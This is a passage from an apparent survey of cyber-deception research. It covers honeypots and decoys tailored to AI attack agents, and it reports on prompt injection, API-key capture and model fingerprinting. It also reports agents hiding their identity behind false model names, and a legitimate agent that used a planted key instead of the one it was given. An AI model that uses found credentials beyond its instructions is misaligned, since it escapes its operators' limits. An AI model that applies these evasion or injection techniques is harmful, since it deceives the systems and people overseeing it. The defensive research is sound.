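Rowe and colleagues counted honeypots as the first step in a contest, ways of detecting them as the second and fake honeypots as the third. The fourth step was what they called "fake fake honeypots", which are real honeypots pretending to be noticeable fakes. They described the honeypots in their own 46-week experiment in this way. They did not expect the steps to continue forever, for these reasons:

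1. A counter to a counter-deception is usually hard to tell from an ordinary deception, so it is just another option in the same game.
2. Earlier contests, over computer viruses and spam, went through bursts of innovation and then slowed down.
3. An attacker needs to make only one bad mistake to be detected, and mistakes become more likely as attacks become more complicated.
4. Fake honeypots give attackers one more thing to worry about, so in the long run the defender benefits.

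They expected a burst of new measures and countermeasures first, and supported this with a game in which each side has three options. The defender's machine can be ordinary, a honeypot or a fake honeypot. The attacker can skip testing, test for honeypots and leave if the result is positive, or follow a positive result with a second test to check whether the apparent honeypot is fake.

In this game, a fake honeypot is never worse for the defender than an ordinary machine. It leaves the attacker worse off under one of the three attacking strategies and makes no difference under the other two. A real honeypot is better still but takes more work to set up.

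When a tenth of machines are fake honeypots, Rowe and colleagues calculate that the second test is worthwhile for the attacker only if it takes less than 0.43 minutes, or about 26 seconds. Attackers should run it when half or more of the machines are fake honeypots. Escalation therefore stops at fake honeypots as long as they remain rare.

Like the giving-up rule, this result assumes that all targets are equally valuable to the attacker. An attacker who needs a particular machine will spend much longer testing it.

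The claim that later steps are not really new is convincing. A fake fake honeypot is a honeypot that looks like a honeypot, which is where the contest began. The levels in the disguise example also repeat, because a machine can only be real or a decoy and can only look like one or the other. The two sides therefore run out of new strategies, but they can still cycle through the old ones and keep finding and copying new tells.

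The history of viruses and spam is weaker evidence. Vetterl and Clayton found a new way to recognise whole families of honeypots in 2018, eleven years after Rowe and colleagues predicted a slowdown. The argument about mistakes applies to both sides, because a defender who overlooks one telltale sign can expose a decoy.

Automation undermines the argument further. Rowe and colleagues thought automated attacks were not a concern because most could not respond to anything unexpected, but AI agents can read an odd reply and try something else. Testing has also become cheap. Under Xie and colleagues' settings, their agent cost about 4 cents to run on an average honeypot. Cheap tests greatly reduce the number of real machines a defender can safely disguise.

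However, the test has to work on real machines disguised as decoys. A list of published decoy signatures doesn't help if the defender has copied those signatures onto real systems. Checking whether a machine can send data out would expose the disguise, unless the defender restricts outgoing traffic on the real machines too.

Attackers also share what they learn. In Rowe and colleagues' model, each attacker has to spend effort testing each machine, but once somebody publishes a tell, everybody else can use it with almost no effort. Sharing can spread mistakes too. Rowe and colleagues note that an attacker who is fooled while developing an automated attack may build the error into it, so the defender benefits every time somebody runs the attack.

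The models also assume that each side knows what every outcome is worth to the other. Thakoor, Tambe and colleagues (2019), in *General-Sum Cyber Deception Games*, call it unrealistic to assume that the defender knows the attacker's preferences perfectly, or that one side's gain is always the other's loss. In the disguise example, suppose the attacker loses 1 by attacking a decoy, instead of the 2 that the defender assumed. The defender can then safely disguise only 20 machines, and would lose all 80 by disguising 40.

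Escalation might also stop because the next step isn't worth taking. *Do You Really Need to Disguise Normal Servers as Honeypots?* compares three games and finds that honeypots help the defender, but that disguising ordinary servers as honeypots doesn't increase the defender's reward. The same can happen in the disguise example. If the defender leaves the real machines alone and makes the 20 decoys look real, the attacker faces 100 identical machines and gains 40 by attacking them all, the same as when half the real machines are disguised. But the attacker breaks into 80 real machines instead of 40, so disguising real machines is still worthwhile for a defender who cares mainly about break-ins.

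### How many steps people and AI models take

The best-known measure of depth of reasoning is a guessing game called the beauty contest. Everybody picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player guesses 33, a level-2 player 22 and a level-3 player 15. With unlimited reasoning, everybody guesses 0.

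Teo (2026) reports in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that people's first guesses cluster near 37, which suggests that most people take only a step or two of reasoning. Zhang and Sarkar mention other experiments where people reached about four levels of reasoning at most, and two-player guessing games where they averaged fewer than two.

Teo also cites an experiment in which leading language models guessed around 18, between levels 2 and 3. That is a deeper level than most people reach, but it isn't a better guess when playing against them. If people average 37, the winning number is about 25, and a level-2 guess of 22 is closer to it than 18. The game is also famous, so the models may have drawn on discussions of it in their training data.

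Zhang and Sarkar tried to rule out the possibility that the models were relying on memory by altering three known games and inventing a fourth. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B on up to ten levels of reasoning. The prompt either described how deeply the opponent reasoned or showed 30 of the opponent's past moves, from which the model had to infer the depth. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the four models for the moves where the opponent's level was easiest to infer.

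| Game | Correct when told the opponent's level | Correct when inferring it |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting money, with a bonus for undercutting | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Auction where losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing a fixed amount | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Five players in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |

When the models were told the level, they could follow long chains of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest, but it was usually just one level short, and its individual steps were nearly always right. The models were much less reliable when they had to infer the level from behaviour, which is closer to what an attacker has to do, since defenders don't tell attackers how deeply they have thought.

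When the models had to infer that an opponent was at level 0, they also tended to predict the opponent's move correctly but then reason several steps too far. An AI agent that did this on a network might suspect elaborate disguises where a careless defender had used none. Nobody has shown that this happens with decoys, and number games leave out the scanning and failed exploits that real attackers learn from.

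It is less clear whether models learn from such feedback. Teo found that small Qwen 2.5 models used much the same strategy in all ten rounds of a game about contributing to a shared fund, including the last, whereas people gradually contribute less. Those models are old, and Teo cites a larger study in which more capable models did stop cooperating at the end. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) points out that earlier research looked at whether models play strategically but didn't isolate how they do it. A model that predicts a defender's next move by continuing a pattern could do well until the defender deliberately broke it.

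If most attackers reason only one or two steps ahead, a defender could disguise more than half of the real machines and still fool them. But attackers who use someone else's tool benefit from its developer's reasoning, so a few developers who think further ahead can make everyone who uses their tools harder to fool.

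## Decoys made for a particular attacker

A tailored decoy is one that the defender designs for a particular attacker or kind of attacker, or changes during the attack. Attackers who use the same tool behave alike in some ways, so if many of them use the same few language models, a defender can study those models and design decoys for them.

Defenders can tailor decoys to an attacker's class, identity or behaviour. Tailoring by class means designing a decoy for a whole group, such as all AI agents, whichever language model they use. Tailoring by identity means identifying the attacking model or its harness (the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands) and choosing a decoy to match. Tailoring by behaviour means changing the decoy's next reply to suit what the attacker has just done. A single system can combine all three.

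### The observe-and-respond loop

Tailoring by behaviour repeats four steps:

1. **Observe.** The defender sees only what happens on their own systems, such as requests, logins, commands and changes to files. The attacker's aims and reasoning stay hidden.
2. **Infer.** The defender estimates what the attacker wants, or what kind of attacker it is. Major and colleagues propose inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from somebody's choices to the rewards that would make those choices sensible. An attacker who ignores ten file servers to reach a database probably values the database.
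3. **Choose a response.** The defender might add a file the attacker seems to be looking for, make a service look easier to break into, or do nothing yet.
4. **Check whether the attacker stays.** If the attacker keeps probing, the decoy is probably working, and the loop starts again.

The last step matters more against AI agents than against older tools. Xie and colleagues point out that a fixed script may keep attacking a decoy it has selected, but an agent can use signs of deception to reconsider whether the machine is worth spending more money on.

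A decoy can adapt to an attacker only after the attacker touches something the defender controls. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes two runs in which an AI agent faced a small web service that leaked a real key on one page and had decoys on others. In one run the decoys were fixed, and in the other they would have generated endless new leads for anyone who opened them. Both times the agent opened no decoys, read the real key and took the protected records in six requests. Two runs of one small model prove little in general, but they show that a decoy's ability to adapt does not help if the attacker has an easier route past it.

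### Decoys for any language model

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) describes Mantis, an early system designed for the whole class of attackers that run on language models. Mantis sets up decoys automatically and relies on prompt injection, which means planting text that a language model will treat as an instruction.

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) collects 15 techniques, most of which don't need prompt injection. In some, the defender plants false notes that a machine has no known flaws. Others offer promising but false leads, or fill the model's limited memory with irrelevant text. One kind of honeytoken is a false password containing characters that people and language models read differently, so the way an intruder copies it shows whether a person or a model did the copying. The defender sets up these decoys in advance, without knowing which model will attack.

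The researchers first tested the techniques separately, placing 249 texts in 17 kinds of location, such as log files and login greetings. Against three attack programs and four models from 2024, the average success rate was between 55% and 68%, depending on the model. But false information counted as a success if it got into the agent's notes, even if it didn't affect the attack.

In a second test, PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, attempted whole attacks on 11 practice machines, three times on each without the defence and three times with ten planted items on the machine. It found a way in on 19 of the 33 undefended attempts and on none of the 33 defended ones. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues describe this as protecting 11 machines with 100% success, but the agent never found a way into three of the machines even without the defence, and on a fourth it found a way in but could not use it. The other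 seven machines are still a strong result against an unsuspecting GPT-4o.

The researchers then gave the attacker knowledge of the defence in several ways. The table shows some of the results, for individual pieces of text.

| Attacker | Planted items recognised | Harmless items rejected | Planted items that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | Not measured | Not measured | 84% |
| Shown relevant excerpts from the paper | 6% | 9% | 78% |
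| Told about the techniques and instructed to avoid them | 99% | 94% | 1% |
| Retrained on examples | 82% | 49% | 11% |
| Majority vote of several detectors | 82% | 25% | 14% |

The instructed attacker avoided nearly every planted item by rejecting nearly everything. The attacker that used a majority vote did best, but Ayzenshteyn and colleagues argue that even it would fail in practice, because it would have a 78% chance of falling for at least one of ten planted items. That calculation treats the ten items as independent, though an attacker that recognises one planted item will probably recognise similar ones.

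They also call an attacker that rejects a quarter of harmless items impractical, but they never tested an informed agent on the 11 machines. An agent with plenty of leads might still break in after discarding a quarter of them. Newer models can also do much better when the signs of a decoy are simple, as Cordeiro and colleagues found with their list of honeypot signatures.

### Replies that change during the attack

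*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) adds web addresses that ordinary users never visit but an attacker's scan will find. When an agent requests one of them, a language model writes a reply based on that request, earlier requests and the state of the real application, so that the replies stay consistent.

AgentTrap's first replies reveal little. If the agent keeps probing and its requests become more precise, the replies show stronger signs of a flaw. Once the agent seems committed, AgentTrap asks for an API key, a secret code that programs use to access a paid service. The agent may then hand over the key it uses to access its own language model.

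Wang and colleagues tested eight attack agents, each with two language models, three times against each defence. The real application had a genuine flaw and remained reachable throughout. Like AgentTrap, one of the comparison defences changed its replies, but it always asked for the key after three contacts. Comparing the two therefore shows how much it helps to judge when the agent is ready.

| Defence | Real application compromised | Agent's key captured |
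|---|---|---|
| None | 46 of 48 | Not applicable |
| Fixed reply | 44 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Changing replies, key requested after three contacts | 43 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| AgentTrap | 38 of 48 | 9 of 48 |

AgentTrap performed best, but attackers still succeeded in 79% of runs. Its lead over the fixed schedule was five runs. The paper reports no significance test, but a simple one that treats all the runs as independent gives a p-value of about 0.26.

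AgentTrap's benefit also came mostly from two agents, CAI and PentestAgent, which accounted for six of the eight attacks it prevented. Their successes fell from five of six to none with the smaller model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but only from six to five with the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The three agents that used Claude models succeeded in 17 of 18 runs without a defence and 16 of 18 against AgentTrap. The Claude models identified the request for a key as an attempt to steal it and refused, but the agents still nearly always broke into the real application.

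*AgentSnare* (2026), a similar system that builds new decoy files and services along the path an agent is taking, did far better. Across 15 web applications and four attacking models, it reports no verified break-in to a real target in any of the 60 combinations, with three attempts at each. The tasks may explain part of the gap. AgentTrap's agents nearly always succeeded when there was no defence. AgentSnare's applications come from CVE-Bench, a collection of 40 web applications with known flaws, and two attackers in a later study broke into only 26 and 20 of those 40 when there was no defence.

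### Moving the attacker to a copy

In that later study, *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) sought a defence that would still work when the attacker found a real flaw. AgentTrap and AgentSnare protect the real application only while the attacker prefers the decoy.

Before any attack, two AI agents read the application's source code, predict where an attacker would strike, and plan decoy pages and false passwords based on those predictions. A program then watches each visitor. It treats visitors as suspicious if their requests look like attacks, and the suspicion is confirmed if they touch a decoy or attack one of the predicted weak points. From then on, every request from that visitor goes to a shadow, an isolated copy of the application with a fake secret inside.

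The researchers compared this plan with no defence, and with an extended version in which a language model added new decoys to the shadow during the attack. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an attack framework that real intruders were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. The table shows how many real applications each attacker compromised.

| Attacker and targets | No defence | Planned decoys | Extended version |
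|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 applications | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new applications | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The designers used observations of Opus 4.8 attacking the first 40 applications, so the first row partly measures how well the plan fits its own examples. The other two rows are more informative because the plan was not based on ARTEX or the new applications. Nine of the 40 ARTEX runs against the planned decoys were missing or invalid, and none of the other 31 ended in a compromise.

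ARTEX often broke into the shadow copy of an application instead of the real one. With the planned decoys, it did so for 14 of the 40 applications and 12 of the 20 new ones. The program typically confirmed ARTEX as an attacker after five or six requests, in less than half a minute. The decoys therefore had to keep ARTEX occupied only until it was identified, which is much easier than AgentTrap's task.

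Adding decoys during the attack made no clear difference. Across 51 applications with valid runs of both versions, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine on 17 with the extended version and 10 with the planned decoys alone, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.17). The extended version added decoys only after confirming an attacker, who was by then already on the shadow, so they could mislead the attacker further but do little to protect the real application. The drop from 5 to 1 for Opus 4.8 was not significant either, and the extended version also had stricter rules for confirming attackers.

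It is also unclear how much the deception added to the detection, because Roh and colleagues did not test simply blocking each confirmed attacker. A separate experiment by Ghifiardi suggests that this comparison matters. An agent stole protected records in 20 of 20 runs when the service leaked a real key. Removing the leak cut the thefts to zero, and so did replacing the real key with a false one. The false key also identified the attacker in 19 of 20 runs. However, a defender can remove a leak only after finding it, and the shadow is meant for flaws that nobody has found yet.

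### Identifying the model and its harness

Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, try to identify the attacker without seeing its conversation. Their honeypots offer something valuable, such as passwords for installing software, but first require information that an ordinary business service might require. One requires the name of the model making the request and a written record of the planned change. The name given may be false, but the writing is also evidence, because models differ in their wording and in the details they include. Pasquini and colleagues compare the writing with samples from known models.

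Harnesses leave different traces. Some hide part of a password before the model sees it, and each responds differently when a command takes too long. One honeypot sets what looks like a normal task and records these differences as side effects.

The researchers tried to identify which of 15 models each agent was running. After they excluded names that agents commonly borrow, the name an agent gave was right in 84% to 90% of runs. The writing alone identified the model in only 45% of runs on one honeypot and 54% on another. When the researchers used the name if there was a valid one and the writing otherwise, they identified the model in 90% to 92% of runs. The rules for harnesses picked the right one out of four in 92% of runs.

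Pasquini and colleagues identify the attacking model but do not choose a different decoy for each one. The other systems described here do not either, so these experiments have not yet shown that knowing which model is attacking helps a defender hold it for longer.

### Mistaken identity and imitation

A decoy can catch a legitimate user. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate AI agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a planted one it found instead, and was cut off. The usual assumption that only intruders touch decoys is weaker when the ordinary users are also language models that search for shortcuts.

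The harm from such a mistake depends on what the system does next. Ghifiardi's system blocked the visitor for 15 minutes. Roh and colleagues' system would leave a customer wrongly confirmed as an attacker in a fake application indefinitely, because it never sends anyone back to the real one. It never confirmed a simulated customer in 117 runs, but the simulated customer only followed links and never logged in, searched or uploaded anything.

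Attackers can also misidentify themselves, whether or not they mean to. In about a third of Pasquini and colleagues' runs, the agent gave at least one false name, often that of an older and better-known model. When the researchers instructed six models to give a particular false name, the combined method's accuracy fell from 95% to 8%. Identification based on the models' writing was still 77% accurate, compared with 81% without the instruction.

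The researchers suggest believing a name only if they have writing samples from that model, which restores accuracy to 79%. This works in their test because all three false names belonged to models outside their collection. An attacker who falsely claimed to be one of the 15 known models would pass the check. The researchers did not ask any model to imitate another's writing. The 77% comes from six models doing one kind of task, and across all 15, writing alone identified the model correctly only about half the time.

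### New models and visible changes

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues expect their techniques to last because they think the weaknesses come from how language models work, not from any particular version. Later results support this only in part. ARTEX, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reported planted secrets as genuine in 30 of its 110 valid runs against decoys, while Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted one in 80 runs. Both models are much newer than those Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested, so the weakness persists in some newer models but has become hard to find in others. Prompt injection has lasted less well. In 2025, adding it already made most of the 15 techniques less effective because models or their safeguards detected it.

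Pasquini and colleagues call deception "a depreciating asset" and use AI agents to design new honeypots, test them on attacking models and revise them. Planning one of Roh and colleagues' defences took 7 to 16 minutes and cost a little over $2 in a typical case. If decoys are this cheap to replace, it matters less that each one soon stops working, but somebody still has to notice when it does.

Tailoring can also create new signs that a system is a decoy. A real service doesn't usually change its answer because a request looks hostile, so a reply that depends on the attacker's behaviour is evidence of a defender. ARTEX flagged one page as probably a decoy because it returned the same credentials whenever a request matched common attack patterns. Differences between what two visitors see could also reveal a defender, but Roh and colleagues did not test attackers who change identity partway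 through. Their planned version marked its decoy links with a label containing "artex", so the attacker could in principle have found its own name in them.

Asking the attacker to identify itself is especially risky. Pasquini and colleagues compared their request for a model name with an ordinary prompt injection asking for the same thing. The request obtained the true name in 14 of 15 runs, and the injection in none of 30. In the 21 injection runs that the researchers could assess, every agent recognised the injection, and 12 concluded that the machine was a honeypot or trap. One warned its operator that other agents might meet the same trap. Another honeypot responds to an obviously false name with an error message suggesting that the agent's behaviour doesn't match it. This may produce a better answer, but an alert attacker can also infer from the message that somebody is checking.

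### What the attackers knew

Only Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave attackers a description of the tailored defence. The other tests used attackers who were at most suspicious or secretive.

| Test | What the attackers knew |
|---|---|
| Ayzenshteyn and colleagues | Uninformed in whole attacks. Informed about the techniques, or trained on examples, when judging single items |
| Wang and colleagues | Not told about the tailoring. One agent, CAI, had standing instructions to check replies for malicious content |
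| Roh and colleagues | Told to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, but not whether there was a honeypot |
| Pasquini and colleagues | Uninformed in the main test. Six models told to hide their identity in another, but not how the honeypot would identify them |

General suspicion did not protect CAI, which gave up its key in five of six runs against AgentTrap. Knowing exactly what AgentTrap does might have protected it, since one extra instruction never to send a key to a target would address that trick. The success rates reported so far for AgentTrap and the Gingerbread House apply to attackers who had not heard of them.

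### When a general decoy is better

The value of a tailored decoy depends heavily on identifying the attacker correctly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a decoy tailored to type A attackers holds 90% of them long enough for the defender to respond, but only 30% of type B attackers. A general decoy holds 60% of each type.

If the defender has to use the same decoy for everyone, the better choice depends only on the share of attackers who are type A. With equal numbers of A and B, the tailored and general decoys both hold 60% on average. The general decoy is better if fewer than half of attackers are type A.

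Now suppose the defender can guess each attacker's type, and uses the tailored decoy only for those who seem to be type A. Let p be the share of attackers who are type A, and e the share of each type that the defender misidentifies. Compared with using the general decoy for everyone, the chance of holding an attacker rises by 30 percentage points for each correctly identified A and falls by 30 points for each B mistaken for an A. Nobody else is affected. The share held is therefore

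60% + 30% × [p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e] = 60% + 30% × (p − e)

The general decoy is better when the error rate e exceeds the share p of type A attackers. For example, if 10% of attackers are type A, a defender who identifies visitors correctly 85% of the time has an error rate of 15% and would do better with the general decoy.

| Share of type A | General decoy for all | Tailored decoy for all | Tailored for apparent As, no errors | 10% errors | 30% errors |
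|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 36% | 63% | 60% | 54% |
| 30% | 60% | 48% | 69% | 66% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 75% | 72% | 66% |
| 80% | 60% | 78% | 84% | 81% | 75% |

In the bottom row, a defender with a 30% error rate should give everyone the tailored decoy instead of guessing each attacker's type, because guessing loses more type A attackers than it gains in type B.

A defender could also build a separate decoy for each type of attacker. Suppose the right decoy holds 90% of attackers and any wrong one holds 30%. If the defender misidentifies a share e of attackers, the share held is 90% − 60% × e, and the general decoy is better when e is above 50%, whatever the mix of attacker types. With Pasquini and colleagues' real error rates, this invented example gives about 85% held when identification is right 92% of the time. Identifying attackers from their writing alone, across all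 15 models, would give between 57% and 62%, roughly what the general decoy achieves with no identification. If attackers lied about their names and the defender believed them, the figure would drop to about 35%.

Attackers can deliberately raise the error rate. In the two-type example, a type B attacker that passes for type A meets a decoy that holds it 30% of the time instead of 60%, so it has good reason to imitate A if it knows about the tailoring. If the two types were equally common, every B imitated A and the defender still recognised 90% of As, the share held would fall to 58.5%, slightly worse than with the general decoy. A new version of model A could also lower the share held, without any imitation. If the tailored decoy held less than 60% of the new version, the general decoy would be better against both types, and correctly identifying the attacker as A would lead the defender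 to use the less effective decoy.

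## What adaptation does to realism

Even a decoy as convincing as the Gingerbread House needs to be tested against attackers like those expected in practice, because a realistic decoy doesn't by itself make a test realistic.

How much fidelity a decoy needs depends on its purpose. A decoy that raises an alarm when somebody scans it needs little more than a believable greeting, while a honeypot that has to occupy a skilled intruder for a week needs files, users and working programs. Ferguson-Walter uses the phrase "realistic enough" and notes that researchers have not sufficiently studied where that threshold lies. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026) points out that the field has no agreed way to measure fidelity for whole networks.

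A decoy has high fidelity if attackers mistake it for a real system, whereas a test has high fidelity if its results carry over to attackers and networks outside the test.

Even if a decoy fools every attacker in a test, the result may not predict how it will perform in real use. The attacker programs written by Reti and colleagues, for instance, could not recognise honeypots, so even the crudest one would have fooled them. If nearly all of a decoy's visitors will be simple scripts that don't check for decoys, however, a test with the same scripts can accurately predict the number of alarms, even though a person would recognise the decoy at once.

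Results can also change while the decoy stays equally convincing. In the last round of the three-person case study, the researchers gave the red team the decoy system's user guide and marketing material. According to Ferguson-Walter, the team still found the decoys harder to identify than it had expected, but it avoided detection because it now knew what set off an alert. Avoiding detection required slower, older methods, which helps the defender, but a defender who expected the same alerts as in the earlier rounds would not have received them.

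### Internal and ecological validity

A test has internal validity if what the experimenter varied caused the difference in results. The Tularosa researchers gave every participant a standard laptop, standard tools and an identical network. If people had brought their own tools, a difference between the groups might have come from the tools rather than the decoys.

A test has ecological validity if its conditions resemble those in which people normally do the task. The standard laptops reduced ecological validity because attackers normally choose their own tools. Participants also worked alone, although more than 70% said they usually worked in teams.

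The case study had the opposite strengths. Its red team worked together, with its own equipment, on a live network. But the same three people took part in all four rounds, so what they learned in one could have affected the next. Ferguson-Walter would have liked to combine the best features of both studies, but that was impractical in a large experiment with hired experts.

Realism can also delay results. Leaving out a planted file made Tularosa's task more like real work, but Ferguson-Walter now thinks the task was too open-ended, which made success hard to score and delayed publication. Attackers' tools and habits change in the meantime, so even a realistic test gradually becomes outdated.

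Defenders and researchers face four other trade-offs. A fully realistic honeypot could harm other people. Removing a sign that gives a decoy away can stop the decoy from working normally. Hiding real systems from attackers can hinder legitimate users. If developers fit decoys and simulated attackers to each other, both may no longer resemble anything outside the test.

### Realism and containment

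Limits on outgoing traffic give honeypots away. Bridges and colleagues note that some botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, check whether a newly captured machine can launch further attacks. Defenders cannot simply lift the limits, because an intruder could then use the machine to attack others.

The defender could let harmless traffic out, but cannot always tell in advance which traffic is harmless. Letting out the first few connections and blocking the rest would pass a quick check like the one Xie and colleagues' agent used. But a spammer who needs the machine to send thousands of messages would still discover that it is a honeypot.

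### Honeypots that run on a language model

Language models seemed to offer a way around this problem. The model reads each command and writes what a real machine would print. No command runs, so the intruder has nothing to take over. Bridges and colleagues describe the hope as combining the fidelity of a high-interaction honeypot with the low risk of a simple one.

Early versions passed every command to the model. Many newer ones put a filter in front of the model that answers simple or repeated commands from stored replies and keeps scanners from reaching it. This saves money and prevents an attacker from running up the defender's bill by flooding the honeypot. Some designs also use a separate component to track what the visitor has changed.

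Language models bring new tells of their own:

- **Delay.** A model may need seconds to write what a real machine prints at once. It also struggles with programs whose display keeps changing, such as a live list of running processes.
- **Inconsistency.** The model writes each reply afresh, so the same question can get two different answers.
- **Lost state.** A real disk keeps a file that an intruder has created. A model knows about the file only if its input still includes the command that created it, and developers often trim that history to save money or fit the model's limits.

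It has been hard to show through tests on the Internet how much these tells matter. In one three-week trial that Bridges and colleagues review, attackers entered an average of 5.83 commands on the best language-model honeypot, compared with 2.96 on Cowrie. Both averages are very low, and simple scanning scripts produced 99.2% of all the activity in the trial.

The trial had very high ecological validity because it used real attackers on the Internet. But a script that leaves after six commands is unlikely to detect that a file has disappeared. Bridges and colleagues call this shortage of capable visitors a "data desert". They argue that AI agents are the most suitable target, because scripts are too simple to justify the cost of a language model and skilled people will recognise a honeypot that uses one. They propose testing honeypots against such agents in a closed environment.

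### Honeyval

*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind. Its honeypots imitate the server side of 16 small web applications, including a forum, a shopping cart and a login service. For each application, the honeypot and the attacker both receive a written specification, and the attacker has a goal, such as deleting a database table or changing the administrator's password.

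The attackers are AI agents running on Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6, either in a simple harness or in the commercial coding tools Gemini CLI and Claude Code. The researchers told the agents that they might be facing a honeypot, and that they should report it and leave if they thought so. Every agent then did the main task, and two control tasks checked the agents and the honeypots separately:

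- In the main task, the agent attacks the honeypot. It cannot succeed, because there is no real application behind the replies.
- In the agent's control task, the same agent attacks real versions of the applications, some vulnerable and some secure. This measures how well it can hack and how often it calls a real application a honeypot.
- In the honeypot's control task, a program sends the honeypot ordinary requests and checks that the replies are correct.

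The control tasks guard against misleading successes, such as a perfect recognition score from an agent that calls everything a honeypot.

The researchers ran five language models as honeypots and repeated every combination five times. For comparison, they wrote simple honeypots that follow fixed rules. The table averages the results over the five models.

| Attacking agent | Requests to language-model honeypots | Requests to fixed-rule honeypots | Language-model honeypots recognised | Vulnerable real applications exploited |
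|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, simple harness | 63 | 19 | 11% | 69% |
| Claude Code | 96 | 40 | 15% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, simple harness | 71 | 12 | 22% | 59% |
| Gemini CLI | 85 | 51 | 49% | 89% |

Overall, the agents sent 78.5 requests to a language-model honeypot, compared with 30.7 to a fixed-rule one. They recognised 24% of the language-model honeypots and a far larger share of the fixed-rule ones. The language-model honeypots were also cheaper to run than the attackers in most pairings, but running Claude Haiku 4.5 as a honeypot cost more than three times as much as running the Gemini 3 Flash agent attacking it.

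Gemini CLI recognised the most honeypots, but it was poor at telling them from real applications. In a separate experiment with one of the honeypots, it flagged 33% of honeypot runs and 26% of runs on real applications as honeypots. It broke into 86% of the vulnerable applications. If it tried equal numbers of secure and vulnerable applications, and never flagged one it had broken into, it must have flagged at least 38% of the secure ones. Secure applications resemble honeypots in that no attack on them works.

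Replying correctly made little difference to how often agents recognised a honeypot. The honeypot running on Gemini 3 Flash passed 97.5% of the ordinary functional tests, and agents recognised it 16% of the time. The one running on GPT 5.4 Nano passed only 71.2%, but agents recognised it 21% of the time. A developer who judged the two by functional tests alone would overestimate the difference in how often agents recognise them.

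The agents in Honeyval were suspicious, but nobody gave them a list of signs that give a honeypot away. The fastest honeypot in the main comparison typically took 3.3 seconds to reply, while a small web application would normally take a fraction of a second. An agent that knew about this difference could probably recognise many more of the honeypots. The agents often mentioned slow replies when they recognised a honeypot, but Vero and colleagues found no clear relationship between a honeypot's speed and how often agents recognised it.

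The test also left out the sign that these honeypots are least able to hide, which is that outgoing connections never arrive. Seven of the 16 goals involve such a connection, either to fetch a file onto the server or to send a user's browser data to the attacker. Claude Code and Gemini CLI could reach only the application and their own language model, so they could not check whether anything had arrived. An attacker outside the test would usually control the receiving address and see that nothing had. The low recognition rates may therefore not apply to attackers who can make this check.

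Vero and colleagues acknowledge that expert human attackers might produce different results, and that future tests need larger applications.

### Removing one tell can add another

Some signs that give away a decoy come from how it works, so removing them can break something else. Language-model honeypots are slow partly because the model has to process the session history and write a new reply each time. Vero and colleagues tried several shortcuts to reduce the delay, using Gemini CLI as the attacker. The table shows the results for DiffusionGemma, a fast model that they ran on their own hardware.

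| Version of the honeypot | Reply time | Functional tests passed | Recognised | Requests received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 seconds | 89% | 50% | 82 |
| Fixed templates for some replies | 0.5 seconds | 59% | 51% | 80 |
| Reuses replies from earlier sessions | 0.2 seconds | 81% | 79% | 79 |
| Model sees the history only when a second model thinks it necessary | 0.9 seconds | 28% | 82% | 130 |

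Reusing old replies made the honeypot three times as fast but much easier to recognise, because a reply that was right in an earlier session may contradict what the attacker has done in this one. Leaving out the history to save money caused so many errors that the honeypot failed most of the functional tests.

The version that agents recognised most often also kept them busy longest, perhaps because they needed more requests to make sense of its contradictions. Similarly, when the researchers instructed the original honeypots to convince attackers that the application was secure, the average number of requests rose from 78.5 to 101.9, and recognition rose from 24% to 45%. That result may suit a defender who wants to observe attackers, since much of the observation takes place before the attacker leaves, but it would not suit one who needs the decoy to stay secret.

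Instructing the honeypots to try prompt injection raised recognition to 50% and reduced the average number of requests to 49. The honeypots also passed fewer functional tests, because they tried to inject instructions even into their replies to ordinary requests.

### Hiding real systems without hindering their users

Attackers and legitimate users see much the same system, so changes that confuse attackers can also hinder users. For example, Rowe and colleagues' fake honeypots would respond slowly and contain few normal files, which would annoy anyone who had to work on them.

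Another way to hide real machines is to keep changing their network addresses, which researchers call moving target defence. In the simulation by Reti and colleagues, the "careful" attacker scans the whole network before it attacks anything. It never won when the machines changed addresses every 25 steps, because its map was out of date by the time it used it. But the simulated network had no ordinary users, so the simulation could not measure how much changing addresses disrupts them, for example by dropping connections or making them find a printer again. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* argues that decoys intrude less on users than moving target defence does.

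Including users in a test can change which defence looks best. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) tested automated defenders on a network of 37 virtual machines, where programs imitated people at work. An automated red team attacked the network for two hours. The defenders could shut down or isolate machines, and the researchers counted both the damage from the attack and the disruption from the defence.

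A simple defender that acted on every alert was good at blocking the attack but caused a lot of disruption. It would have looked excellent in a test without users or false alarms. Five people experienced in reading security logs kept overall harm lowest and handled false alarms better than any of the automated defenders. The experiment tested responses to alerts rather than decoys, but a test of disguised real systems could count disruption to users in the same way.

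### Fitting decoys and attackers to each other

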